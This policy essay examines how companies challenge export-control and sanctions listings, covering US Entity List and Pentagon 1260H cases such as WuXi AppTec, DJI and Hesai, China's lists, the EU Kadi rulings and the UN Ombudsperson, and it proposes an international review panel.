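A party under financial sanctions can ask a judge to review the evidence against it or the Treasury's refusal to delist it, but a company on the Entity List ordinarily can get neither kind of review. In August 2026 a federal court upheld sanctions on a person whom the Treasury had linked to oil sales benefiting Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to LAW.co's *Nabizada v. Blinken* (2026). The Treasury had disclosed the unclassified part of its file and given the court the classified part to read in private. The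 U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Basengezi v. Smith* is an example of a challenge to a refusal to delist.

### Getting onto the Entity List, and off it

The Entity List is the main US export control designation and includes Huawei and SMIC. Officials may list a foreign party if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has been involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. In August 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) issued a rule that widened the grounds for listing and stated explicitly that a listed party may ask for removal.

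The list has since grown a great deal in scale and scope, as Moloney (2025) describes. In October 2019 the Commerce Department began listing companies for human rights abuses, and in December 2024 it added 140 parties in a single rule, most of them connected with China's chip industry.

The End-User Review Committee makes these decisions under the procedure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member can propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal unless all members agree to wait.

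A majority of the four departments can add a company to the list, but removal must be unanimous, so a single department, such as Energy or Defense, can block a removal but not a listing. In Wassenaar, by contrast, a single objection blocks a new entry.

A department that loses the vote can appeal to a more senior interagency committee, then to a review board and finally to the president. The senior bodies do not need unanimity, so a department that favours a removal can succeed there even if one other department objects. The company has no right to appeal to these bodies, so it depends on a department to do so.

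The regulations do not require the committee to warn a company before listing it. Companies usually learn of the decision from the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, where the explanation may be a sentence or two about a whole group of companies. Getting more information is slow. The memory chipmaker YMTC was listed in December 2022, and almost three years later a federal judge ruled that the Bureau had still not justified withholding documents about the decision, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). The judge said the Bureau had done little more than recite that releasing classified information would cause damage.

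A company can request removal by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons and any supporting information. The same 30-day deadline and unanimity rule apply. The reply must state the decision and that it is final, but need not give reasons, and the company cannot use the Bureau of Industry and Security's normal appeals procedure. According to the Bureau, the committee also reviews the whole list every year, so a company can in principle be removed without a request.

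The Commerce Department sometimes removes companies from the list. In February 2024 it listed Sandvine, a Canadian network equipment company whose products Egypt had used for web monitoring and censorship. It removed Sandvine that October, after the company undertook to leave dozens of countries. It also removed one Chinese company, together with six aliases, in November 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *US Removes Chinese Firm from Export Blacklist for Smoother Trade*. But the committee sends refusals only to the company that asked, so nobody outside the government can work out how likely a request is to succeed.

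### Why American courts seldom help

American courts normally review agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge strike down a decision that lacks evidence or sensible reasons. Congress exempted export control decisions from this review in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company can still argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but the appeals court ruling in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022) shows that this argument offers little help.

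Changji Esquel ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the United States has determined that China imprisons Uyghurs and subjects them to forced labour. In July 2020 the Commerce Department listed Changji and ten other Chinese companies, stating that Changji used forced labour. Changji denied this and asked to be removed from the list. Talks with the Department failed, according to Just Style's *Esquel workers globally pay price for US shoddy enforcement action*, and the company asked a court to suspend the listing.

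Changji's main argument was that Congress had not authorised listings for human rights abuses in the 2018 act. The clause that creates the list refers to a passage about weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and critical infrastructure, while human rights appear only in a separate passage on foreign policy. The court pointed to a catch-all clause that lets the Department take other necessary steps unless the law prohibits them. To win, Changji needed to find a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the act, and the act's silence on human rights listings did not count as one.

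Changji also argued that the Department had broken its own regulation because the notice contained no "specific and articulable facts" about the mill. The court doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* by breaking its own rules. Even if it does, the court reasoned, weighing the facts would restore the review that Congress had ruled out. The Department won without any judge considering whether the mill used forced labour.

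Changji's complaint also relied on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking away liberty or property without "due process of law", usually meaning notice and a chance to reply. The company had not raised this claim when it asked for the suspension, so the court left it undecided.

### The Pentagon's list

Courts do review a second American list. Section 1260H of a 2021 defence act requires the Pentagon to name the "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, and Congress did not exempt that list from the APA. The June 2026 edition has 188 companies, according to Holland & Knight. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) counts 65 additions (17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries) and 10 removals.

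The Pentagon's list began as a report to Congress, which later added penalties. The list does not restrict exports, but since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not buy from a listed company, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy have their own restrictions. So a company can get a judge to review a listing that makes it lose federal contracts, but not one that cuts off its supply of American technology.

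The phone maker Xiaomi won an early challenge to its listing. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed it under an older law, and an executive order would have stopped Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon cited the company's spending on 5G and artificial intelligence and a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. In March a judge suspended the listing, finding that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award and that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The Pentagon took Xiaomi off the list in May.

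The government lost more embarrassingly in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. WuXi AppTec develops, tests and manufactures drugs for other companies and earned about 70 per cent of its 2025 revenue from American customers. The Pentagon justified the listing in one sentence, stating that WuXi was indirectly owned by the Chinese body that manages state companies and indirectly affiliated with China's defence science agency and army. WuXi saw parts of the internal report behind that sentence only after it sued.

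According to the report, a fund belonging to a state aviation company owned 5.32 per cent of WuXi. But according to the web posts it cited, WuXi shares made up 5.32 per cent of the *fund*. WuXi calculated that the fund had held about $200,000 of its shares, or 0.001 per cent of the company. A 5.32 per cent stake in WuXi would have been worth about $850 million, over forty times the fund's total assets.

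The evidence of affiliation was also weak. The Pentagon concluded from a Chinese government table of drug studies that WuXi had obtained approval for studies with universities under the defence science agency, and for one at a military hospital. But the table listed other organisations, mostly global drug companies, as the applicants, and listed WuXi or a subsidiary only as a "third-party laboratory". The University of Michigan was the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of the same universities, and the judge wrote that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

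The judge suspended the listing on 7 August 2026, eight weeks after WuXi sued. By then customers had cancelled contracts and a supplier had stopped shipments, and WuXi could not have recovered these losses from the government even if it had won the case. The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November, but "without prejudice", meaning it could list the company again, according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

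### DJI: thin evidence and a blacked-out page

DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, had a harder case to make because it had to dispute an inference rather than a misreading. The Pentagon listed it in October 2022, refused its request for removal and listed it again in 2024 and 2025. One ground was that DJI knowingly received help from China's military planning apparatus. The evidence was a news article reporting that a state planning commission had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and that such centres receive tax breaks and cash subsidies.

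DJI replied that the article showed it was eligible for these benefits, not that it received them. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the appeals court held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI received them. The law requires only evidence that a reasonable mind might accept, and a company would normally use a tax break it was eligible for. DJI also complained that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same status but were not listed. The court answered that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

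DJI won on a different point. Both sides accepted that the law also required the Pentagon to show that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out all of its explanation on this point except the heading. The lower court had upheld the finding without reading the classified version, relying instead on the government's arguments in court and facts from elsewhere in the report. The appeals court said judges may not supply an agency's reasons for it. It sent the case back so that the lower court could read the classified pages and consider whether DJI or its lawyers might see any of them.

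### A right to answer first

Four days later, on 18 August, the same appeals court gave listed companies their most useful ruling so far, in a case brought by Hesai, which makes lidar, the laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. The Pentagon listed Hesai in January 2024. After Hesai sued, the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with additional grounds and evidence. In July 2025 the lower court found the evidence sufficient. It accepted Hesai's definition of a "defense industrial base" but held that a company need not actually supply weapons makers to be covered by the law, as Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reported.

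*Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) reversed that result without deciding whether the evidence was good enough. The court held that listing a company triggers the constitutional right to due process because it both damages the company's reputation and changes its legal position, by barring it from competing for certain federal contracts. The Pentagon must therefore tell the company before it finalises a listing, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, at least in writing.

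DJI had also made a due process claim and lost. Its lawyers argued only that the listing had almost entirely shut the company out of its trade, which was hard to maintain when it had about 90 per cent of the world's consumer drone market. They did not rely on the loss of federal contracts, the argument on which Hesai won. The outcomes differed more because of what the lawyers argued than because of how the Pentagon had treated the two companies.

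The Pentagon had objected that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties to the Chinese state by spinning off assets or concealing ownership. The court wanted a specific reason to expect this from Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was watching it. It also refused to treat the lack of a hearing as harmless, because nobody could know what Hesai would have said. But it left the listing in place while the Pentagon repeats the process. By December 2026 WuXi was off the list, while Hesai and DJI were still on it after winning in court. Alibaba also won a ruling in October, but on a related lobbying ban rather than the listing (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting*, 2026).

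A company on the Entity List might now be able to use Hesai's argument. The court in Hesai's case based its ruling partly on a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a Wisconsin police chief had posted a notice forbidding shops to sell liquor to a woman. An Entity List designation is more like that notice than the Pentagon's list is, because it forbids others to sell to a named party. A clause that removes APA review also does not clearly remove constitutional claims.

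A constitutional challenge faces two obstacles. First, the government will argue that nobody has a right to receive American exports. Second, the same appeals court held in 1999 that a foreign body without property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights. The Pentagon's list covers only companies that operate in the United States, but the Entity List can also include companies that don't. A company with an American subsidiary or warehouse therefore has a plausible case, while one with only a factory in Wuhan probably doesn't. No appeals court has yet decided the point.

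### China's lists

China began to build its own system in 2020. Its Export Control Law lets the Ministry of Commerce list foreign importers and end users that break end-use rules, use controlled items for terrorism or "may endanger" China's national security and interests. Exporters generally may not sell controlled items to listed parties. The ministry listed 28 American companies in January 2025, most of them in the defence industry, and another 28 in April in response to US tariffs.

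Regulations on dual-use items that took effect in December 2024 added a milder "watch list" for buyers that fail to cooperate with checks on how they use a product. Exporters can still apply to sell to them, but they must submit a risk assessment, and the ministry's usual deadline for deciding does not apply. A buyer can leave the watch list by cooperating with the check.

To leave the stricter list, a company must show that it has taken steps so that the original ground for listing no longer applies. The ministry then decides, and neither the law nor the regulations provide for a vote among departments or an independent panel. This route suits a company that has changed its conduct, but offers little to one that says the listing was wrong from the start. If the ministry refuses an export licence, the applicant can ask for an administrative review, whose result is final. The law provides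 no equivalent for a listing, and no foreign company has publicly overturned one in a Chinese court.

China uses the Unreliable Entity List, which it also created in 2020, to punish foreign companies for boycotting Chinese firms or harming Chinese interests. On paper, its procedure is fairer than the American one. A company may defend itself during an investigation, but the ministry can skip the investigation if it considers the facts clear. In September 2024 the ministry began investigating PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, over an alleged boycott of Xinjiang cotton, and gave the company 30 days to respond. It listed PVH on 4 February 2025, the day new American tariffs on China took effect. The timing suggests that the ministry considered more than PVH's response.

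### Secrecy, speed and foreign plaintiffs

The need to keep evidence secret is a reason to limit who reads it, but not to bar judges from reading it. Officials who oppose judicial review argue first that the evidence is often secret, but the cases give this limited support. WuXi's listing rested on public web posts and a public table, so reviewing it endangered no source. When evidence is classified, the government can show it to the judge alone, as the Treasury does with sanctions and as Congress provided for the Pentagon's list in 2024. This is hard on the company, which cannot answer evidence it has not seen.

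The need for speed is a better argument, and it is stronger for export controls than for procurement. A company that learns it will soon lose access to American chips can stockpile them, as Huawei did in 2020 when the United States gave its suppliers 120 days before a tighter rule took effect. The *Hesai* ruling allows for such cases by letting the government postpone the hearing if it shows a particular need. But the risk of stockpiling ends once the listing takes effect. That risk can justify listing a company first and hearing its case a month later, but Changji's listing was two years old when the appeals court declined to look at the facts. The Pentagon could not claim urgency over WuXi either, because it told Congress in October 2025 that the company belonged on a list that it did not publish until June 2026.

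The argument that foreign companies have weak constitutional rights is legally sound, but it determines what courts must do only when Congress has given a company no right to sue. Congress can still provide for review if it thinks review would produce better lists, and it has left the Pentagon's list open to review.

### Mistakes, bargaining and allies

WuXi's case is the best evidence for more review. The company briefed Pentagon officials in 2024 and again in November 2025, and wrote to the deputy secretary hours before the listing appeared. But the Pentagon never told WuXi that it was relying on the 5.32 per cent figure, so these contacts did not expose the mistake about it, which one letter could have corrected. Showing a company the unclassified evidence beforehand, as *Hesai* now requires, would have cost far less than the lawsuit and the lost contracts.

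The frequency of such mistakes is harder to estimate, because only a handful of the 188 companies have sued, and companies with a good case are more likely to do so. In the DJI and Hesai cases, the lower court found the evidence sufficient. For the Entity List, there is almost no evidence of how often mistakes occur, because no court examines the facts. That list may be more accurate than the Pentagon's, since several departments vote on each name, but outsiders can't check.

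Review would do less to stop governments from using listings as bargaining chips. In May 2019, days after the Commerce Department listed Huawei, President Trump said that the company might be part of a trade deal. China listed 28 companies in April 2025, then suspended its restrictions on them two days after the two countries announced a tariff truce. The Pentagon also raised suspicion in February 2026, though its motive remains unknown. It posted a new list naming Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD and withdrew it the same day without explanation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Government withdraws published annual list of companies with Chinese military ties* (2026).

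A judge asks whether the stated reasons and the evidence support a listing. If they do, an additional political motive will usually not matter. When a government trades a removal for a concession, the company has no reason to sue. Removal from the Entity List requires a unanimous vote, which gives some protection because one department can resist a hasty removal. But the final decision in such a dispute can fall to the president, who is also negotiating the trade deal.

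The effect on allies is mostly inferred. With no common list of companies, the United States has to persuade each partner separately that a buyer is dangerous, and a partner that has seen one bad file will be more sceptical of the next. WuXi's file would have been particularly awkward to show Denmark. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk had sought approval for the study that supposedly tied WuXi to the Chinese army, and WuXi's subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories.

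## How an international body could hear challenges

The UN Ombudsperson, a single official, is the closest thing to an international appeal body for listed parties. Since 2010 the Ombudsperson has heard requests from people and organisations that want to leave the Security Council's sanctions list for supporters of ISIL (the Islamic State) and Al-Qaida. About two-thirds of the requests that completed the procedure have succeeded. The Security Council created the office after lawsuits in Europe cast doubt on whether its list could be enforced there.

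### Kadi and the EU courts

In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, as a suspected supporter of Al-Qaida. The EU froze the assets two days later. Neither body showed him the evidence or let him reply, and the UN had no procedure for removing a name. From 2002 a listed person could ask their own government to raise the case with the government that had proposed the listing, as Biersteker and van den Herik explain in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (2025). This did not help people whose governments chose not to get involved.

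Kadi sued in the EU courts and lost at first, but the EU's highest court, the European Court of Justice, ruled for him in September 2008 (*The Court Annuls the Council Regulation*, 2008). The judges reviewed only the EU regulation that carried out the UN's decision, not the decision itself. They held that EU courts must test every EU law against fundamental rights, even one that the Security Council has required. They accepted that the EU could not have warned Kadi in advance, because he could have moved his money. But once the freeze was in place, the EU had to give him the reasons and a chance to answer them. The judges left the freeze in force for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

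The European Commission sent Kadi the UN committee's summary of reasons, read his comments and relisted him on 28 November. In 2010 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled that listing too. In July 2013 the higher court dismissed the appeals, ruling that the EU could not impose the measures without evidence of his involvement in terrorism, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013).

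The 2013 Kadi II ruling still governs how EU judges review sanctions. A court must check "whether the facts alleged are made out", as quoted in *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), a summary on the legal website European Sanctions. The authority, not the listed party, bears the burden of proof. One well-supported reason is enough to uphold a listing. A reason may rest on suspicion if facts support the suspicion, as Kadi's law firm, Carter-Ruck, notes. In later cases, judges have accepted a set of clues, often press articles and company records, if these are specific and consistent.

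The authority can withhold material from the party if disclosure would endanger security. The judges can then read the material themselves, consider whether a summary would let the party answer, and give less weight to whatever the party could not contest. They ignore any reason the authority has not supported with evidence before the court. In Kadi's case the EU had little to disclose, because the UN committee had sent it a summary but no evidence.

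A party that wins in court may not stay off the list for long. There is no official count of how often the EU relists a party after losing, but examples are easy to find. Kadi was back on the list twelve weeks after his 2008 victory. In September 2013 the General Court annulled the listing of Iran's national shipping line, IRISL, because the arms shipments the EU had cited did not amount to support for nuclear proliferation. EU governments widened the listing criteria in October and relisted IRISL in November, and the court upheld the second listing in 2017. The Russian billionaires Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven won in April 2024 but stayed under sanctions because the EU had already renewed the listings they challenged.

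The EU has time to prepare a new listing after the General Court annuls a regulation. The judgment takes effect only after the time for an appeal, which is at least two months, has run out or an appeal has failed.

### The UN Ombudsperson

Security Council sanctions bind every UN member. According to Biersteker and van den Herik, the Kadi litigation raised fears that European governments would stop applying the sanctions if the EU's highest court ordered them to, and that other countries would then take their own obligation less seriously. The Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009 and strengthened it in 2011.

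A listed person or organisation starts by writing to the Ombudsperson to explain why the listing is wrong or out of date. The Ombudsperson passes the petition to the sanctions committee, made up of all fifteen Security Council members. The Ombudsperson has four months to gather information from sources including the committee's members, the government that proposed the listing and the petitioner's own government, and can extend this stage by two months.

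A two-month dialogue follows, which the Ombudsperson can also extend by two months. The Ombudsperson puts the governments' allegations to the petitioner, usually face to face, and passes back the answers. The Ombudsperson then writes a report with a recommendation, based on whether the information available today gives a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. A person who helped Al-Qaida in 2001 can therefore get off the list by showing a genuine break with it.

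If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the listing, it stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members vote to keep it, a rule called reverse consensus. An objecting member's only other option is to send the case to the full Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. No member has ever done this, and the committee has never overturned a recommendation.

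For example, the case of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman, took almost fourteen months. The committee received his petition on 28 December 2023. The information stage took six months, and the dialogue and report took four. The Ombudsperson presented the report on 23 December 2024, and Dumont came off the list 60 days later, on 21 February 2025.

By March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions and completed 105 of them. Of these, 72 succeeded and 33 failed, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The success rate has fallen. In August 2017 the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2017) had recorded 16 refusals in 73 completed cases, so petitioners have won 15 of the 32 cases completed since then. The most likely explanation is that the people whom governments listed hastily after 2001 petitioned early and won.

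The number of lawsuits suggests that the office has done what the Council hoped. Biersteker and van den Herik count 51 court challenges to UN listings between 2000 and 2023. Before the office opened, 17 of the 18 challenges concerned the Al-Qaida list. Since 2016 nobody has gone to court over that list, and all 17 challenges since 2017 have come from people and companies on UN lists that the Ombudsperson does not cover. Part of the fall in Al-Qaida cases may reflect the age of the listings, since most of the hasty ones date from the early 2000s. But new lawsuits over the other lists show that listed parties were still willing to sue.

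The office is also fragile. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract, and the UN has been too short of cash to guarantee funding for longer periods. In one case the UN could not pay for the trip to interview the petitioner, so the committee extended the deadline by two months. Slow translation has delayed decisions in other cases. Richard Malanjum, who held the post, resigned in March 2025 with effect from October. The mandate runs only until June 2027. The United Nations (2024) reported that fourteen Council members voted for the last renewal and Russia abstained.

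### The Focal Point

People and companies on the other UN lists, such as those for North Korea and Libya, have a weaker procedure. In 2006 the Security Council set up the Focal Point, an office that received requests for removal and forwarded them to the relevant sanctions committee without assessing whether they were justified.

In July 2024 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to reform its Focal Point procedure for delisting. The American delegate said the reform took four months of negotiations and was the Council's first action on delisting procedures in 18 years (*General issues relating to sanctions*, UN Security Council, 2024). Under the adopted text, a new Focal Point will gather information for up to four months, hold a two-month dialogue and write a full report (UN Security Council, 2024). This copies most of the Ombudsperson's procedure but leaves out the recommendation.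 After the report, the request goes forward only if a committee member or another government involved in the case asks for it to. The committee then decides by consensus, as it normally does.

| | Ombudsperson | Reformed Focal Point |
|---|---|---|
| UN listings covered in 2024 | 344 | 520 |
| Recommends an outcome? | Yes | No |
| If committee members disagree | A recommended removal goes ahead | The party stays listed |
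| If nobody acts | The party comes off after 60 days | The request fails after two months |

The decision rule greatly affects a party's chance of removal. Suppose that each of n members accepts a removal with probability p and that they decide independently. Under consensus, every member must accept, so the chance of removal is pⁿ. Under reverse consensus, one acceptance is enough after a favourable recommendation, so the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With fifteen members who are each 90 per cent likely to accept, the party has a 21 per cent chance of removal under consensus and is almost certain to be removed under reverse consensus. Even if each member is only 10 per cent likely to accept, the chance under reverse consensus is 79 per cent. Governments follow their allies, so the true gap is smaller, but a petitioner would still much prefer reverse consensus.

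A request to the Focal Point can succeed when governments support it. In 2021 EU courts annulled the EU's travel restrictions on Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of Libya's former ruler. She then used the old Focal Point procedure with the Libyan government's backing. In October 2023 the UN committee lifted her travel ban but kept her assets frozen.

The Council asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint the new Focal Point within three months. In May 2025, ten months after the vote, the UN was still telling petitioners on its website that the new procedure would begin only after that appointment.

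Several governments wanted to extend the Ombudsperson to every UN list, but some permanent members of the Council opposed this, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024), a briefing from an independent group that follows the Council. The reform was a compromise between these positions. Switzerland objected that an earlier draft was too strict because it required a government to recommend removal. The final text lets a government ask for a decision without recommending an outcome.

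### Designing a review body for export controls

There is no common list of companies subject to export controls, so an international review body would first need listings to review. A group of allies could draw up a joint list for it, or it could hear challenges to any national listing that one member has asked the others to copy. The second option needs less agreement in advance, and review would begin when one government's evidence starts to affect another country's companies.

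Listed companies are the obvious petitioners. Subsidiaries need their own right to petition when a restriction reaches them through a parent, since they may dispute that the parent controls them. The UN's experience is of little help with either group, because only six of the 112 petitions to its Ombudsperson came from organisations alone.

Challenges from states are harder to handle. Malaysia, for example, might want to contest its place among the countries where the United States sees a high risk of diversion. A reviewer could assess that against published criteria, such as how many chips inspectors failed to find at the address on the licence. But the American arms embargo on China is a political decision, which no reviewer could find factually wrong. China took a broader complaint about American chip controls to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. The United States responds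 to such complaints that each country judges its own security interests, and the case never reached a panel. A new body would do better to hear states only on questions of fact.

If the members' diplomats decide challenges, the government that made the listing helps to judge its own case. A single ombudsperson is cheap and quick but easy to pressure. A panel of three that excludes nationals of the listing country and the petitioner's country would be harder to influence. Its members should have fixed terms and a budget that no government can withhold during a case.

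Appointments also need protection from a single member's veto. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new judges, whose appointment required consensus. An export control regime could avoid this by letting reviewers serve until their successors are appointed, or by naming an outside official to choose reviewers if members cannot agree.

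Export control listings are often predictions, so requiring proof of wrongdoing would defeat their purpose. But predictions rest on facts, and a reviewer can apply a different standard of proof to each. The reviewer could require the listing government to show first that its facts are more likely than not to be true, and then that a reasonable official could see a risk in them.

Under this process, the American listing of WuXi AppTec would fail at the first step because the Pentagon had misread the ownership figure. DJI's listing would be a closer case. American judges let the Pentagon infer that the company received its subsidies, but a reviewer who asked whether this was more likely than not might want evidence of a payment. Like the Ombudsperson, the reviewer should also ask whether the listing is justified today, so that a company that has ended a harmful business can get off the list.

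**Secret evidence.** A government might learn from an insider that a company's machines are in a military laboratory. One way to protect the source is to give the company only a summary of the evidence, perhaps with the type of machine and the year. This works when the company can check the claim against its own records, but the company can't respond to a summary that is too vague.

Britain also uses "special advocates", lawyers with security clearance who see the secret file and argue for the party. After reading the file, they generally cannot discuss it with the party without permission, so they may never learn of evidence, such as an invoice, that would answer the allegations.

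The Ombudsperson reads secret material under arrangements with individual governments, of which there were 22 by March 2025, plus one special arrangement. This access lets the Ombudsperson question the evidence before making a recommendation, but the petitioner has to trust that the Ombudsperson knows what to ask. An export control panel could combine the methods by reading the file, giving the company a summary and letting a security-cleared engineer or lawyer test the evidence the summary omits. If a government refused all of this, the panel could disregard the allegation, as EU judges do.

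Fourteen months is too long for a manufacturer that needs parts every week. WuXi lost contracts within eight weeks of its listing. An export control body could be quicker than the UN because the listing government should already have a file. The process could take five months: one for the government to hand over the file, two for questions and answers, one for the report and one for members to object.

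A listing should normally stay in force while a challenge is pending, as it does at the UN. Suspending every challenged listing would encourage companies to stockpile, and a company could petition just to gain a few months of deliveries. The panel could allow narrow exceptions, such as spare parts for machines already delivered, and the listing could lapse if the government missed the deadline for submitting its file.

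An international panel cannot remove a company from the US Entity List, and Congress is unlikely to give it that power. But a ruling could still bind the regime's members in their dealings with one another. If the United States lost a challenge and kept the company on its list, the other members could stop enforcing the restriction. The United States could also promise not to use its foreign direct product rule against allied companies that sell to the company. The company would still lose its American suppliers, but it could buy from Dutch or Japanese ones.

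The members would also need a rule on relisting, or a government could relist a party that had won its challenge, as the EU did with Kadi. They could allow a new listing only on facts that the panel has not considered. Applying new criteria to old facts, as in IRISL's case, would need a vote of the members.

### One petition under two designs

Selat, a hypothetical company in Penang, makes machines that test finished chips. A group of ten governments keeps a joint list, and one of them, country A, has learned from a secret source that six of Selat's machines are in a Chinese military laboratory. In March, the group adds Selat to the list for supplying the Chinese military.

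The report about the machines is true, but Selat sold them in 2023 to a dealer in Hong Kong, who resold them without telling Selat. In 2024 Selat found out that the dealer had lied about another customer, and it stopped supplying the dealer. Selat does not know which sale the listing refers to.

Under a weak design like the Focal Point, Selat petitions on 1 April. It can only say that it has never knowingly sold to the Chinese military. Country A replies that its information is classified. On 1 October the office circulates a report with both statements and no recommendation. The other nine governments have no reason to quarrel with country A over someone else's company, so nobody asks for a decision and the request fails automatically on 1 December. Even if one of them had asked, country A could have blocked the removal alone.

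Under the stronger design, country A gives its file to the panel by 1 May. The panel tells Selat the machines' model and year of sale but says nothing about the source. Selat finds the sale within days and sends the dealer's false end-user statement and its own 2024 letter ending the relationship. On 1 August the panel reports that country A was right about the machines but that nothing suggests Selat will supply the laboratory again. It recommends removing Selat and considering the dealer for listing instead. Country A objects, but two other governments accept the report, so Selat comes off the list on 1 September.

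If the panel instead found an email in which Selat's sales manager discussed the laboratory with the dealer, Selat would stay listed under both designs. If country A changed its mind and the others agreed, Selat would come off the list under both. The designs differ only when the evidence no longer supports a listing but the government behind it still wants to keep it.

Reverse consensus also helped Selat because two governments were willing to disagree with country A. The UN committee nearly always contains rivals, so a unanimous rejection is unlikely. In a small group of close allies, all the others might follow the United States, and the petitioner would then lose despite a favourable report. Such a group could let a recommendation take effect unless two-thirds reject it in a recorded vote with reasons. This is safer for the petitioner only if the listing government cannot vote. Otherwise,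 that government and a few loyal allies could reject the recommendation, which the unanimity requirement was meant to make difficult.

### Why governments would resist

Intelligence agencies would be the first to object, because a careless summary could send a source inside a Chinese chip company to prison, and agencies do not like relying on an international official's discretion. The Ombudsperson's 22 arrangements show that some governments will share secrets with a reviewer they trust, but not much more, since those governments all wanted to stop Al-Qaida and most UN members have no such arrangement. The Ombudsperson also reports that some states will discuss sensitive information only in person.

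Many cases would require little secret evidence, as the Pentagon's use of public sources against WuXi and DJI suggests. Governments could start by submitting only listings they can defend with open or declassified material. They would keep the rest on their national lists, which allies would not have to enforce.

Governments that list many companies would also lose leverage in trade talks, since an offer to lift a listing is worth less if a panel might soon remove the company anyway. But governments could still remove a party for political reasons. In November 2025 the Security Council voted to take Syria's president off the ISIL and Al-Qaida list, with fourteen members in favour and China abstaining, as the United Nations reported in *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2799 (2025)* (2025). A panel would restrict only the use of listings that the evidence does not support.

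Washington's best reason to accept review is probably that it could help European listings survive in court, since Washington wants European companies to stop selling to the listed buyers too. If the EU wrote a joint list of companies into its own law, a listed company could sue in the EU courts, and the EU would have to produce evidence. Without evidence from Washington, it could lose, as it lost to Kadi. A panel that had already tested the file would give European governments a stronger case to defend, although EU judges would still decide for themselves.

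Rivals could flood the system with petitions. The Ombudsperson has received about seven or eight a year, roughly 2 per cent of the names on the list, but that is a poor guide to how many the panel would receive. The Ombudsperson thinks many people on the list don't know the office exists, whereas large Chinese companies have lawyers and often their government's support. If a joint list had 1,000 names and a tenth of them petitioned each year, the panel would receive 100 cases a year, almost as many as the Ombudsperson has accepted in fifteen years.

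The panel could manage that number with enough staff and some filters. It could hear a parent and its subsidiaries together, charge a fee that it refunds to successful petitioners, and return repeat petitions that contain nothing new, as the Ombudsperson already does. A hundred well-supported petitions from companies would mean that governments had been careless in listing them.

The Ombudsperson's record is weakest as evidence about disputes between great powers. It shows that states will let an independent official correct their mistakes when they agree on the enemy and the petitioner matters little economically. Most petitioners have been individuals, and none was a company like Huawei, whose removal from a list would shift billions of dollars in sales between rival economies. No member has had reason to send a case to the full Council, where any permanent member could use its veto. For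 the lists on which the great powers disagree more, including North Korea's and Libya's, the Council chose a Focal Point that cannot make recommendations.

An export control group without China would avoid some of this, since its members would review one another's evidence and no rival would have a vote. The hardest petition would then come from a Chinese company that one ally wants to keep listed and another wants to sell to, a kind of case the Ombudsperson has never decided.

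## What members must tell one another

When a government refuses an export licence, the buyer can ask a supplier in another country for the same item. Officials there may not know about the refusal, so members of all four multilateral regimes have agreed to tell one another about licences they refuse.

Governments talk about export controls in four situations that are easy to confuse. A member sends a routine notice to report a decision it has already made. It consults another member when it wants that member's view before deciding. It sends a diversion warning when goods may already be on their way to the wrong user, so the warning cannot wait for the next meeting. Contact with a rival state in a crisis needs a separate channel, such as a hotline, because the rival is often the country the controls target.

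### Notices of refusal and undercutting

A denial notification is a notice from one member to the others that it has refused a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement's rules for these notices are in its founding text, reprinted in *Basic Documents* (2015). For items on the "Sensitive" and "Very Sensitive" lists, members report each refusal separately, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. The notice normally includes the item, the quantity, the stated use, the reason for refusal, and the names and addresses of the buyer and any middlemen.

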